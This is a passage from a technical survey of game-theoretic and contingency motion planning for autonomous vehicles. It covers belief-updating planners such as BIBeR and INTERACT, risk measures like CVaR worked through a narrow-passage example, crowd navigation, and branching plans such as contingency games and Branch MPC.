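3. Each path receives a reward R. The reward falls if the path hits or comes too close to another car's possible paths, and the fall is larger when those paths carry more weight. The ego vehicle's plans also earn rewards for progress and comfort.
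4. The path's weight w becomes w · exp(c·R), where c is a confidence between 0 and 1. Its new probability is proportional to w times its original probability.
5. The algorithm updates the ego vehicle first and then each other car, always using the latest weights. After ten rounds, the ego vehicle follows its most probable plan.

These rounds add no new paths. Suppose LAformer predicts a 60% chance that a car behind the ego vehicle will keep its speed and a 40% chance that it will brake. If keeping its speed has a reward of −1.5 because the ego vehicle is likely to merge, and braking has a reward of 0, one update with c = 1 lowers the probability that the car keeps its speed to 25%, while one with c = 0.2 lowers it to 53%.

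The confidence c comes from using Bayes' rule to compare how well the forecast after the game reasoning and LAformer's original forecast explain the car's motion so far. If drivers repeatedly fail to make room when the game predicted they would, c falls, and the planner relies more on the original forecast.

The order of updating largely determines who gives way. If the ego vehicle updates first in each round, the others adapt to its plan, whereas if it updates last, it adapts to theirs. Distelzweig and colleagues report a significant drop in performance when it updates last. The rewards also favour the ego vehicle, because the other cars get no reward for progress. Their drivers' desire to get ahead is reflected only in LAformer's probabilities, which have less influence with each round of multiplication. Two cars running BIBeR could therefore each start by expecting the other to make room,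 and only the confidence term would correct that expectation.

The table gives average scores out of 100 in nuPlan, a driving simulator built from recorded traffic. The lane-change scores come from only 30 hand-made scenes. SPDM chooses among the same kind of proposals as BIBeR but assumes other cars keep their current velocity. BIBeR-CV uses that assumption to discard unsafe proposals, then applies the game reasoning to the rest.

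| Planner | Lane changes, rule-based traffic | Lane changes, learned traffic | Routine scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer | 30.5 | 38.0 | 78.1 |
| SPDM | 84.1 | 63.4 | 88.5 |
| BIBeR | 81.2 | 70.0 | 87.4 |
| BIBeR-CV | 84.5 | 66.0 | 89.6 |

The most informative comparison for BIBeR is with SPDM. Against traffic controlled by a model trained on human driving, BIBeR beat SPDM by 11% in lane changes but did slightly worse in routine scenes. The gain came from keeping a safer time to collision, for which BIBeR scored 86.7 and SPDM 66.7. BIBeR made slightly less progress and was less comfortable. It also did worse than SPDM in rule-based traffic, which LAformer's forecasts fit badly.

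Most of the improvement came in the first round of updating. In one set of mixed scenes, the score rose from 61.9 before any update to 89.9 after one and 90.9 after ten. With ten rounds, computing took 257 milliseconds, which is too slow for a planner that has to replan ten times a second. With one round, it took 183 milliseconds.

A joint predictor already rules out most collisions, but when Distelzweig and colleagues replaced LAformer with a joint predictor based on GameFormer, the score on 80 difficult scenes fell from 55.6 to 49.4. They argue that the joint predictor had already fixed one order of passing for everyone, which left no alternatives to choose from in the game. The replacement was also a different network, so weaker forecasts may explain part of the drop.

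### One forecast for each intention

*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that does not use rounds of mutual adjustment. It assumes that other drivers respond to what a car appears to be trying to do rather than to its exact path. The planner picks five varied plans, such as an early or a late lane change, and uses a learned traffic model called SMART to predict how everyone would react to each. It then improves each plan using the forecast made for that plan, with a penalty for moving away from the original version.

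INTERACT scored 89.1 on the 30 lane changes with rule-based traffic, ahead of BIBeR-CV. Its forecasts are conditioned on the car's plan. Ignoring the plan lowered the score by 4.4 points, but made almost no difference in a broader set of difficult scenes. Without the penalty, the car made more progress, but its score for time to collision fell by more than 6 points because the search found plans that looked safe only when judged against reactions predicted for a different plan.

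Self-play remains competitive with this approach. The TerraZero policy scored 70.9 on 80 difficult scenes, compared with 58.3 for INTERACT. On the full set of 335 scenes, INTERACT scored higher, 79.1 to 71.3.

### Learned beliefs compared with game-based beliefs

A learned model can learn driving habits that are hard to express in an objective function, such as the quick left turns of Pittsburgh drivers, if its training data include them. It can also predict hesitation and mistakes, which an equilibrium leaves out.

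Learned models are weak at predicting behaviour that is missing from their recordings. People seldom pull out in front of a driver who refuses to yield, so the recordings contain few examples of what happens next. A game-theoretic model can still compute a response from its cost functions, but the response is only as good as those functions. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate detector for plans unlike any in the training data, to stop the planner from exploiting forecasts that the data don't support.

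The predicted order can also be unstable. A network that computes each forecast from scratch may reverse the order after a small change in speed, unlike a local game solver that starts from its previous solution. BIBeR's probabilities concentrate on one outcome during its ten rounds, but this does not guarantee the same outcome a tenth of a second later. Rahmani and colleagues say that earlier surveys of traffic modelling neglected requirements including stability over long simulations and valid predictions of what an intervention would change.

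Sampling is another source of instability. If one order has a probability of 5%, 32 independent samples have a 19% chance of missing it entirely. INTERACT uses a single sampled forecast for each of its five plans. If a driver would refuse to make room 30% of the time, that forecast has a 70% chance of showing the driver yielding, with no sign of the risk.

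## Choosing one action under an uncertain belief

Suppose the planner summarizes its belief about the other driver as q, the probability that the other car will go first. If the ego vehicle can only go or yield at the narrow passage, it should go when q is below 9.4% and yield otherwise. Human drivers often roll forward slowly instead, ready to brake. Adding this third option changes the best action for most values of q.

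### Creeping forward

Suppose creeping delays the ego vehicle by 6 seconds if the other car goes, because the ego vehicle has to stop again and let the other car pass. If the other car yields, the delay is 2 seconds, because the ego vehicle enters a little late.

| Ego vehicle | Other car goes | Other car yields | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 100 | 0 | 100q |
| Yield | 4 | 10 | 4q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 6q |
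| Creep | 6 | 2 | 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q |

Going has a lower expected cost than creeping when 100q < 2 + 4q, which means q is below 2/96, or about 0.021. Yielding has a lower expected cost than creeping when 10 − 6q < 2 + 4q, which means q is above 0.8. Between these two values, creeping has the lowest expected cost. At q = 0.094, for example, the expected cost is 2.4 for creeping and 9.4 for both going and yielding.

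Yet creeping is not the best reply in either equilibrium. If the other car goes, creeping has a cost of 6 and yielding only 4. If the other car yields, creeping has a cost of 2 and going has none. A planner that picks one of the two orders of passing and acts on it will therefore never creep. Creeping is a hedge, and is worthwhile only because the ego vehicle doesn't know which order the other driver expects.

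### Decision rules

Minimising expected cost is one way to choose from this table. Most-likely planning treats the more probable order as certain, so the vehicle goes when q is below 0.5 and yields when q is above 0.5. The worst-case rule chooses creeping, because its largest cost is 6, compared with 10 for yielding and 100 for going. Minimax regret subtracts from each cost the cost of the action that would have been best in hindsight, then chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. This is also creeping, with a maximum regret of 2, compared with 10 for yielding and 96 for going.

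Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.1 and q = 0.02, the worst tenth of outcomes after going consists of the 2% in which the cars meet and another 8% in which nothing happens, so its CVaR is (0.02 × 100 + 0.08 × 0)/0.1 = 20. The CVaR of creeping is (0.02 × 6 + 0.08 × 2)/0.1 = 2.8, and that of yielding is 10. Creeping therefore has the lowest CVaR, although going has a slightly lower expected cost than creeping at the same q (2.0 versus 2.08).

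| Rule | q = 0.02 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Go | Go | Yield |
| Expected cost | Go | Creep | Yield |
| CVaR, worst tenth | Creep | Creep | Creep |
| Worst case | Creep | Creep | Creep |
| Minimax regret | Creep | Creep | Creep |

Most-likely planning does worst at q = 0.3, where its expected cost is 30, compared with 3.2 for creeping. A threshold of one half makes sense only if the two mistakes are about equally bad, and here one is nearly ten times as bad as the other.

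Minimizing expected cost uses the whole belief but makes no allowance for errors in it. With the five speed readings discussed earlier, a planner that wrongly treats correlated readings as independent calculates q as 0.018 instead of 0.21. It therefore chooses to go, although at the correct q going has an expected cost of 21, compared with 2.8 for creeping.

The worst-case and regret rules don't use q, so they avoid this error, but they also can't take good evidence into account. Both would select creeping even if the other driver had stopped and waved the ego vehicle through. In general, the worst-case rule is far more restrictive than it is here, where creeping has little downside. A car whose only aim is never to crash "would never leave the garage", as Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*.

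CVaR equals the expected cost when α is 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. In this example, the ego vehicle goes only if q is below α/48. With α = 0.1, it goes only if q is below about 0.002 and yields only if q is above 0.967. CVaR can also be read as protection against a wrong belief. With α = 0.1, it equals the highest expected cost when the probability of any outcome may be up to ten times what the planner thinks. Raising q from 0.02 to 0.2 gives expected costs of 20 for going and 2.8 for creeping, the same figures as before.

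Two other popular measures have flaws that Majumdar and Pavone illustrate with small examples. The first, value at risk, is the cost that outcomes exceed with probability at most α. It does not account for how bad those outcomes are, so at α = 0.3 it ranks a one-in-five chance of losing ten billion as less risky than a one-in-five chance of losing 3, if the first option's other outcomes are very slightly better. Chance constraints, which cap the probability of a collision, do not account for severity either. The second measure is the mean cost plus the variance. Given four equally likely situations, it ranks costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as riskier than costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4, although the first set's cost is no higher in any situation.

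### Who should set the risk level

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires each robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's risk. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and a very cautious one would ask for the worst possible cost. Banking has a real precedent: in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards, changed its guidelines on market risk from value at risk to CVaR. For robots, Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the risk measure from how people weigh risks in the same task, and they leave open how lawmakers should take part.

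Copying human drivers would also copy whatever risks they impose on others. At the passage, going instead of creeping saves the ego vehicle's passengers two seconds, but a crash would also involve the people in the other car. That is a reason not to leave the choice to the passengers or the manufacturer alone.

A regulator would also have to check the cost table. The threshold for going drops from 0.021 to 0.002 if the car plans for the worst tenth of outcomes, but it drops by the same amount if the car minimises expected cost with a crash cost of 964 instead of 100. If the regulator fixed only α, the manufacturer could still control how boldly the car drives by choosing the crash cost.

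A CVaR limit can be inconsistent when the vehicle replans. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan that fails the limit at the start but would pass it one step later in every situation that could arise. Applying CVaR recursively, to the next step's cost plus the risk remaining after it, removes the inconsistency. However, the resulting number is harder to explain to a regulator because it is no longer the average of any simple group of outcomes.

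### Putting several hypotheses into one game

The table treats the other driver's choice as fixed, regardless of what the autonomous vehicle does. Several game-theoretic planners model how the vehicle and the driver respond to each other, while allowing for more than one hypothesis about the driver's behavior.

An early design came from Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*. If a car ahead may or may not change lanes, the game contains two copies of it, one for each intention. Each copy has to avoid the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle has no collision constraint of its own. Instead, it minimises

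J_ego + Σₖ [pₖ/(1 − pₖ)] · Jₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of hypothesis k and Jₖ is the cost to that copy. At pₖ = 0.99 the weight is 99, so the ego vehicle does almost anything to spare the copy from having to swerve or brake. At pₖ = 0.01 the weight is about 0.01, and the copy has to get out of the way. Probability thus determines who is responsible for avoiding a collision. The method needs feedback strategies, because the ego vehicle has to foresee how its position will change what each copy does.

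In simulated motorway scenes, this produced a range of behaviour from slowing down for a possible lane change to driving past at full speed. The midpoint of the range did not always fall at even odds. When the ego vehicle was unsure how fast a car was approaching from behind, it behaved halfway between the two extremes at a probability of about 0.66. In another scene, it was nearly certain both that one car was approaching fast and that another would cut in, so it chose a moderate speed to accommodate both. Laine and colleagues point out that avoiding the car cutting in should come first. They propose manually lowering the probability that the other car is approaching fast, but the adjusted probabilities no longer really represent the vehicle's beliefs.

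A more basic limitation is that the design assumes a driver at the narrow passage with a 2% chance of going first will still brake in time, so the crash cost of 100 never enters the calculation. Laine and colleagues tested single plans for uncertain intentions, without replanning. Most took 2 to 3.4 seconds to compute, and the two slowest took 19 and 31 seconds.

MPOGames, which So and colleagues published in 2022, deals directly with uncertainty about the equilibrium. It treats the ego vehicle's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the equilibrium z that the others are following. Exact solutions are usually out of reach, so the planner uses an approximation called QMDP and chooses the action u that minimises

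Σ_z b(z) · [l_z(x, u) + V_z(x′)].

In this formula, b(z) is the belief, l_z is the cost of the next step, and V_z is the cost of carrying on from the next state x′ if equilibrium z is the true one. The planner chooses its current action using the full belief but assumes that z will be known one step later. This assumption keeps the computation short however far ahead the game extends, but it also means that the planner gives an action no credit for revealing the other driver's choice.

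In a small example from the paper, one agent, the follower, wants to stay close to another that will move to −1 or +1, with a slight preference for +1. Solving for one equilibrium at a time sends the follower 0.55 towards one side or the other. With a belief of 52% to 48%, MPOGames hedges by keeping the follower at 0.

MPOGames approximates each V_z by a quadratic. A weighted sum of upward-curving quadratics has only one minimum, which may lie between the actions that suit each equilibrium. Well before a merge, an intermediate speed still lets either car go first, but when two agents meet head-on, the intermediate action can be the unsafe averaged sidestep described earlier.

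So and colleagues tested the planner with two one-tenth-scale model cars that had to merge into one lane. They ran each pairing ten times and counted a run as a success if both cars merged without colliding or stopping. When both cars were set to yield, no runs succeeded. When neither would yield, two of the ten runs succeeded because one car happened to be well ahead. Every pairing in which at least one car inferred the equilibrium succeeded all ten times, whether that car used MPOGames or most-likely planning.

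These results support inference more than hedging. Of the two inferring planners, only MPOGames produced a smooth merge when both cars used it. The most-likely planner kept switching between the two merging orders when beliefs were near 50%, and when both cars used it, delays in the system made them accelerate and brake in large swings. Both planners were given the two equilibria and everyone's cost functions in advance.

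### Merging with a matrix of manoeuvres

A planner can also turn a merge into a table much like the one for the passage. In *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*, Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023) let the ego vehicle choose a gap and then keep its lane, change lane or probe. Probing means moving to a line between the two lanes, a sideways form of creeping. The nearby drivers, treated as one player, either assert themselves or yield. For each combination, the planner simulates five seconds of traffic and adds up penalties for danger, delay, discomfort and distance from the target lane. It also rewards actions that help reveal the other drivers' intentions.

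The planner searches this matrix for Nash equilibria and for Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes its best reply. The ego vehicle can be either leader or follower. A second stage plans a path that starts the same way for every equilibrium and branches later. Building the matrix took about 10.5 milliseconds, and the second stage took about 1.1 milliseconds.

Zhang and colleagues ran 100 four-second merges from recorded traffic. The other cars either replayed their recorded paths or followed a model that reacts to the car in front.

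| Planner | Collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, reactive traffic | Distance left to target lane, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash and Stackelberg branches | 0 | 0 | 1.21 m |
| Nash equilibrium only | 0 | 0 | 1.20 m |
| Stackelberg equilibrium only | 1 | 0 | 1.13 m |
| Assumes the others yield | 1 | 0 | 1.13 m |
| Potential game | 6 | 2 | 0.78 m |
| Iterative linear-quadratic game | 5 | 1 | 0.92 m |

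The planners that got closest to the target lane also collided most. One collision in 100 is too few to distinguish the first four planners, and allowing for several equilibria did not change the collision count. It did help in a scene where another driver slowed for a second and then sped up. The planner that expected drivers to yield crashed. The time to collision, if vehicles kept their current speeds and headings, fell to 2.5 seconds for the planner that followed a single Nash equilibrium and stayed at or above 4.1 seconds for the one with several branches.

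### Equilibria that allow for mistakes

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) builds caution into the definition of equilibrium. Each agent chooses its strategy to do as well as possible against the worst behaviour within a distance ε of what it expects from the others. In the paper's street-crossing example, ε is the share of probability that can shift from the expected action to other actions. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary Nash equilibria, and setting ε = 1 gives worst-case planning.

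In the example, a car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, while a parent and daughter can wait or cross. Without randomising, there are two Nash equilibria: the car keeps its speed while the family waits, or the car stops while the family crosses. Worst-case planning makes the car stop and the family wait. The outcome where the car slows down and the family waits is not among these solutions, but it becomes an equilibrium at ε = 0.03 and is the only one from ε = 0.11 to 0.65. Above 0.65, the car again stops while the family waits.

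Slowing down is the cautious action here, as creeping is at the passage. There, if the ego vehicle expects the other car to yield but allows for a probability of up to ε that it will go, creeping is better than going once ε exceeds 0.021. Unlike creeping, slowing down belongs to an equilibrium, so both sides can expect it. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would slow down too, but offer no driving data to support this.

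Caution can make coordination harder. In a coordination game in *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026), making the players more averse to bad outcomes eliminated every equilibrium in which they choose definite actions and left only randomised ones. Randomised equilibria are a poor way for drivers to decide who goes first.

Other planners adjust their caution to how much they know. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) requires the CVaR of the safety margin, calculated over the smallest margins, to be at least

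h_safe + κ · tr(P).

Here h_safe is the basic requirement, P is the covariance matrix of the estimate of the human driver's characteristics, tr(P) is the sum of its variances, and κ sets how much extra room to leave per unit of tr(P). The extra room shrinks as the estimate improves, so the autonomous vehicle treats cautious and aggressive drivers similarly at first and differently later.

### When one plan has to suit every prediction

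Creeping has a cost of 2 if the ego vehicle speeds up once it sees the other car yield. Fixed-uncertainty planning can't plan for this response, because it chooses one sequence of actions for all hypotheses, as if the vehicle would learn nothing more.

The earlier timing example shows the effect. Neither car can enter the passage in under 2 seconds, and their entries must be at least 3 seconds apart. Suppose B will enter at 4 seconds if it goes first and at 7 if it yields. If B goes first, A must enter by 1 second, which is impossible, or at 7 seconds or later to be safe. If B yields, A must enter by 4 seconds or at 10 seconds or later. A can therefore safely enter in both cases only at 10 seconds or later, which is longer than it needs to wait under either hypothesis, even if B is yielding.

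If the planner looks only eight seconds ahead, it finds no acceptable entry time. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid single sequences, which can be too cautious or may not exist. Replanning helps because the car can drop its pessimistic plan when new evidence arrives, but that plan still determines the first step. Peters and colleagues' contingency games instead include the expected learning in the plan.

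### The freezing robot problem

In crowds, this difficulty is called the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how a planner in a sufficiently complex setting classifies every way forward as unsafe, and then stops or detours needlessly, although a workable path usually exists. One cause is that uncertainty about each person's position grows with time, until the areas people might occupy cover the whole floor. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) still lists worst-case planning in dense crowds as a cause of freezing.

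Better forecasts alone do not solve this problem. If people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a perfect forecast of their paths leaves no gap for it, even if they would be willing to step aside. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) similarly argues that a robot that doesn't account for cooperation will choose a highly evasive path instead of adjusting its movement so that people can make room.

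Trautman addressed this by predicting the movements of the robot and the people together. His model starts with a separate forecast for the robot and each person, then multiplies the probability of every joint future by a factor that is small if any two of them come close to each other. The robot follows its own path in the most probable joint future, in which everyone gives way a little.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Their 488 runs also included tests of other planners and human operators. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, at which point the experimenter stopped the robot. The planner without cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. A cooperative planner that assumed one known goal per person was unsafe in 28%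 of 89 runs, and one that allowed for several possible goals was unsafe in 19% of 108. Cooperation therefore made more difference than better forecasts of where people were going.

The uncooperative planner failed mainly because it tried to drive along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. A simpler planner that drove straight ahead and slowed for people was always safe, but it stopped making progress when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the experimenter walking near the robot probably influenced the crowd. The robot also moved slowly, so people had time to respond to it.

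At the passage, assuming cooperation means assuming a low q. If each car plans on the other making room, both go. That mistake is much less dangerous for a slow robot in a cafeteria than for a car. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the planner that always assumed others would yield had no collisions in reactive traffic, but it collided when a recorded driver did not make room. It is safer for a planner to give cooperation a probability and update it with each new observation than to always assume it.

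Recent planners relax the demand for certainty in other ways. Probst, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Easy Way Through*, include a general expectation of cooperation in their estimate of collision risk and use it to steer towards gaps in a crowd, which usually makes the path slightly longer. In *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025), three simulated cars meet at an intersection, with a total allowed risk of 5% divided evenly among the constraints and time steps. When the cars plan jointly, one crosses ahead of the other two. When that car instead uses a planner that treats the others as separate from its own decision, it waits for both, which is safer but slower.

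To handle cases where no action meets the safety limit, *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) allows a small amount of extra CVaR at each step, but penalises and caps it. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) first plans with the safety limits as penalties, so it always has a candidate path. It then checks that path and a fallback manoeuvre against error bounds that it keeps adjusting to recent forecasting mistakes. The robot moves only if the pair passes.

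## Plans that branch once the uncertainty resolves

When q is 0.5 at the narrow passage, the best single action is to creep, which loses 4 seconds in expectation. A driver who knew the equilibrium would yield and lose 4 seconds if the other car was going, or go and lose nothing if it was yielding, for an average loss of 2 seconds. Knowing the equilibrium would therefore save 2 seconds on average. Coasting is better than creeping if the ego vehicle loses less than 2 seconds by coasting until the equilibrium is clear.

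Knowing what the other car will do is worth 2 seconds for every q between about 0.021 and 0.8, because creeping is 2 seconds worse than the right action whatever the other car does. Outside that range it is worth less (0.5 seconds at q = 0.95, for example), because the ego vehicle would probably have chosen correctly anyway.

Imperfect evidence helps much less. Suppose coasting reveals a sign that is right nine times in ten. If the sign points to the other car going, q rises to 0.9, and the ego vehicle yields at an expected cost of 4.6 seconds. If it points to the other car yielding, q falls to 0.1, which is still too high for the ego vehicle to go, so it creeps at an expected cost of 2.4 seconds. The average is 3.5 seconds, which saves half a second. A sign that is right 99 times in 100 saves about 1.5 seconds.

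Counting on this information helps in the earlier timing example, where car B would enter the passage at 4 seconds or at 7, and a single plan that was safe in both cases kept A out until 10 seconds. Suppose A is 20 metres away, travelling at 5 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs about 4.2 metres to stop, so it can keep its speed for about 3.2 seconds and still either enter at 4 seconds or stop and enter at 7. If B's choice becomes clear within those 3.2 seconds, A loses almost nothing by not knowing it at the start. A plan like this, with a common first part and a separate continuation for each hypothesis, is called a contingency plan.

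### Contingency games

In 2023, Peters and colleagues built such plans into a game. Their main example is the pedestrian in the middle of the road who may be heading for either kerb. The car has a belief b(θ) over her possible intents θ, and it makes one plan r_θ for each. The game also contains one copy of the pedestrian per intent, with a plan p_θ. The car chooses all its plans together to minimise

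Σ_θ b(θ) · J_car(r_θ, p_θ),

and the copy with intent θ chooses p_θ to minimise her own cost, J_θ(r_θ, p_θ). Every pair of plans must avoid a collision. One more constraint makes the car's plans usable:

u_θ(t) = u_θ′(t) for all intents θ and θ′ and every time step t < t_b.

Here u_θ(t) is the car's control at step t in plan r_θ, and t_b is the branching time, when the planner assumes it will know the true intent. Until then the car can't tell the intents apart, so it must act the same way under all of them. After that, the plans can differ. The belief stays fixed before t_b and then jumps to certainty, which is a crude model of learning but keeps the game solvable.

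Each copy of the pedestrian responds only to the car's plan for her own intent. The copy heading left, for instance, doesn't consider what the car would do if she were heading right. Only the car is uncertain in this model, since the pedestrian knows her own goal and, in effect, which branch the car will take.

A solution is a local generalized Nash equilibrium among the car and all the copies. To find one, Peters and colleagues write down everyone's first-order conditions. Each constraint h ≥ 0 has a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which measures how strongly the constraint affects the plan. At a solution, at least one of h and λ is zero, so a constraint with room to spare has no effect. Equations combined with such pairs form a mixed complementarity problem, for which general-purpose solvers exist. This problem has a block of variables for each intent and a small extra block for the rule that early controls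 must agree, which is the only link between the intents.

### Choosing the branching time

The extreme values of t_b give two familiar planners. At t_b = 1, no controls have to agree, so each plan is the one the car would make if it were certain of that intent. The plans may start differently, and the car can carry out only one. If it follows the plan for the more probable intent, it is doing most-likely planning. In the pedestrian example with even odds, that puts it on a collision course half the time. When t_b equals the last step of the horizon, the plans never separate, which is fixed-uncertainty planning. The car then treats both sides of the road as blocked and brakes hard.

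With a branching time in between, the car moves forward slowly and favours the side that suits the pedestrian's more probable intent. Peters and colleagues computed plans for 70 starting positions of the pedestrian, over a horizon of 25 steps of 0.2 seconds each. Branching at step 5 gave a lower average cost than never branching. The cost was especially low when she started in the middle of the road, because she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, whichever kerb she chose.

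The planner has to estimate when certainty will come. Peters and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the belief,

H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) · log_K b(θ),

where K is the number of hypotheses. It is 1 when all are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Their rule works as follows.

1. Take one intent and the path that the last solution predicted for it. Pretend that the pedestrian follows this path exactly.
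2. Update the belief on the first k predicted states, and find the smallest k that brings the entropy down to 0.25.
3. Do the same for every intent and use the largest k as the branching time. The minimum is 2, so that the car always has a single first control to apply.

A threshold on entropy doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. With two hypotheses, an entropy of 0.25 means a confidence of about 96%, or q = 0.04 at the passage. Going then has an expected cost of 4 and creeping has one of 2.16, so a planner that treats the uncertainty as resolved goes too early.

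The rule also tends to underestimate how long the uncertainty will last, because it assumes that the person moves exactly as predicted. In the earlier speed example, starting from even odds, two readings of B's speed should settle the question according to the rule. If the actual readings are 4.3 m/s, it takes four.

Other planners use different tests for when to branch. *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) branches when the predicted futures become statistically distinguishable, which is an estimate of when the car will know which one is happening. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) looks for the latest moment at which the shared path still leaves a safe continuation for every prediction, which is the deadline for knowing. For A, 20 metres from the passage, that deadline is about 3.2 seconds away. If A is likely to find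 out later than that, it has to slow down now to postpone the deadline.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, recommend using a reachability calculation to set a safe window and an optimiser to choose the branching time within it. They warn that branching before the uncertainty resolves is dangerous, while branching late makes the vehicle keep a fallback for conflicting futures longer than necessary. *RACP* (2024) also found that the branching time affects the maximum risk the ego vehicle perceives.

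### What the simulations found

Peters and colleagues tested complete planners, which updated their beliefs and replanned at every step, in two simulated encounters. The first was with the pedestrian. In the second, an automated car was trying to overtake a human-driven car that was stuck behind slow traffic and might change lanes. Each run lasted 6 seconds and began with even odds on the other road user's intent. They used 70 starting states for each of the other road users and five levels of human rationality, which determined how closely people kept to their predicted paths and so how quickly their intent became clear.

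The two planners that relied on a single forecast, most-likely planning and one that assumed everyone would keep a constant velocity, failed significantly more often than the rest. All the planners that kept every hypothesis, including fixed-uncertainty planning, failed in fewer than 1% of runs at every level of rationality. Branching therefore made no visible difference to safety in these tests, but it did reduce cost. The lowest cost came from an "oracle" contingency game that was given the true branching time, t_b, which a real car could not know. The contingency game with the entropy rule had the next lowest cost, below both fixed-uncertainty planning and a contingency game that always assumed certainty one step ahead, so much of the advantage depends on a good estimate of t_b.

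In the runs Peters and colleagues illustrate, the first observations pointed to the wrong intent. The most-likely planner committed to that intent and collided. The fixed-uncertainty planner braked and sped up only once the intent was certain, while the contingency game avoided both the collision and the heavy braking. Real pedestrians don't follow a solution of the car's game, so they would probably reveal their intents less clearly.

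### Putting equilibria on the branches

The hypotheses in these experiments are intents. When the ego vehicle meets the van at the passage, the branches could instead represent which vehicle goes first, but this would require more than relabeling them.

Copies of a pedestrian with different destinations have different cost functions, so their solutions tend to differ. Two copies of the van would have the same cost function, and a local solver could converge to "van first" for both, so the plan would omit the other order. The planner would have to start each copy from a different equilibrium or constrain the order in each, with "A enters before the van" in one and "the van enters before A" in the other.

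The planner can keep b(θ) fixed until t_b when θ is a pedestrian's destination, but the order at the passage depends on how A approaches. The planner should therefore also give "van first" more weight when the shared part of the plan is slower.

Zhang and colleagues, whose merging planner chooses from a matrix of manoeuvres, already have a tree in which every branch is a Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium. They avoid the first problem by checking the cells of the matrix for equilibria, so the branches are distinct before the path optimiser starts. The optimiser then holds the other cars' motion fixed in each equilibrium. They also assume that the other driver keeps to one equilibrium over the whole horizon and that the ego vehicle will have identified it with certainty after the first split. The tree splits at its root, so the branches share only the first control, which lasts a tenth of a second.

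Even this short common part made the car steer more smoothly. Over 100 merges among replayed cars, a standard measure of heading acceleration was 0.12 rad/s² with the tree and 0.14 with a single Nash equilibrium. In the scene where another driver slowed and then sped up, it was 0.09 with the tree and 0.18 with the single equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smoother steering to the tree softening abrupt changes of manoeuvre between planning cycles. But the weights come from the current belief and don't change with the path the optimiser is considering.

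### Earlier planning trees

Preparing a plan for each outcome is older than its use in driving. *Planning for Contingencies* describes Cassandra, a planner from the 1990s that worked with symbolic actions. When a step depended on an unknown, such as which of two packages held a bomb, Cassandra copied its goal for every possible outcome and built a branch for each. No branch could rely on an outcome other than its own.

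Control engineers reached a similar structure through model predictive control (MPC), their name for receding-horizon planning. Early worst-case versions used a single sequence of controls that had to withstand every disturbance. By 1998, engineers had replaced the sequence with a tree whose branches responded to disturbances as they happened, but the tree grew exponentially with the horizon. Contingency planners for cars kept only a few branches. As Zheng and colleagues recount, Hardy and Campbell planned several paths with a shared beginning for obstacles that might move in mutually exclusive ways, and Alsterda and colleagues prepared a "Plan B" for a sudden loss of grip. In most of this work, other road users followed fixed forecasts with fixed probabilities.

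Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control*, made the probabilities depend on the ego vehicle's own plan. Their method, Branch MPC, gives the other driver a short list of policies, such as keeping speed, slowing down or changing lane. It splits the future at regular intervals according to which policy the driver adopts, and computes a matching tree of paths for the ego vehicle. A policy that would bring the other driver into conflict with the planned path becomes less likely:

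P(π_i) ∝ exp(min{s_i, η}).

Here s_i is the other driver's safety margin under policy π_i, and η is a cap that makes all comfortably safe policies about equally likely. The optimiser can then lower its expected cost by improving the path on a branch or by making a high-cost branch less likely.

In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, Branch MPC nudged the ego vehicle forward beside a car that might have moved into its lane. After 2.5 seconds it estimated that such a move was very unlikely, and the ego vehicle overtook. A planner that needed a single path avoiding all the other car's possible paths stayed stuck behind. Branch MPC also stayed behind when it minimised the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes (CVaR) instead of the worst 90%. The tree had two layers, with 3 and 9 branches, and took less than 100 milliseconds to solve. Chen and colleagues also ran the method on a four-legged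 robot that had to get past a remote-controlled one.

Branch MPC and contingency games each leave out an effect that the other models. In Branch MPC, the ego vehicle's plan changes the probability of each policy the other car might follow, but not the motion within a policy, which depends only on the other car's own state. In a contingency game, people adjust their motion to the ego vehicle, but the probabilities are fixed. Branch MPC also doesn't use the other driver's past behavior, and its branching times are fixed in advance. A later version in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) can build the tree from a model of how the other driver reacts or, more simply, by adding random variation to the other driver's current controls.

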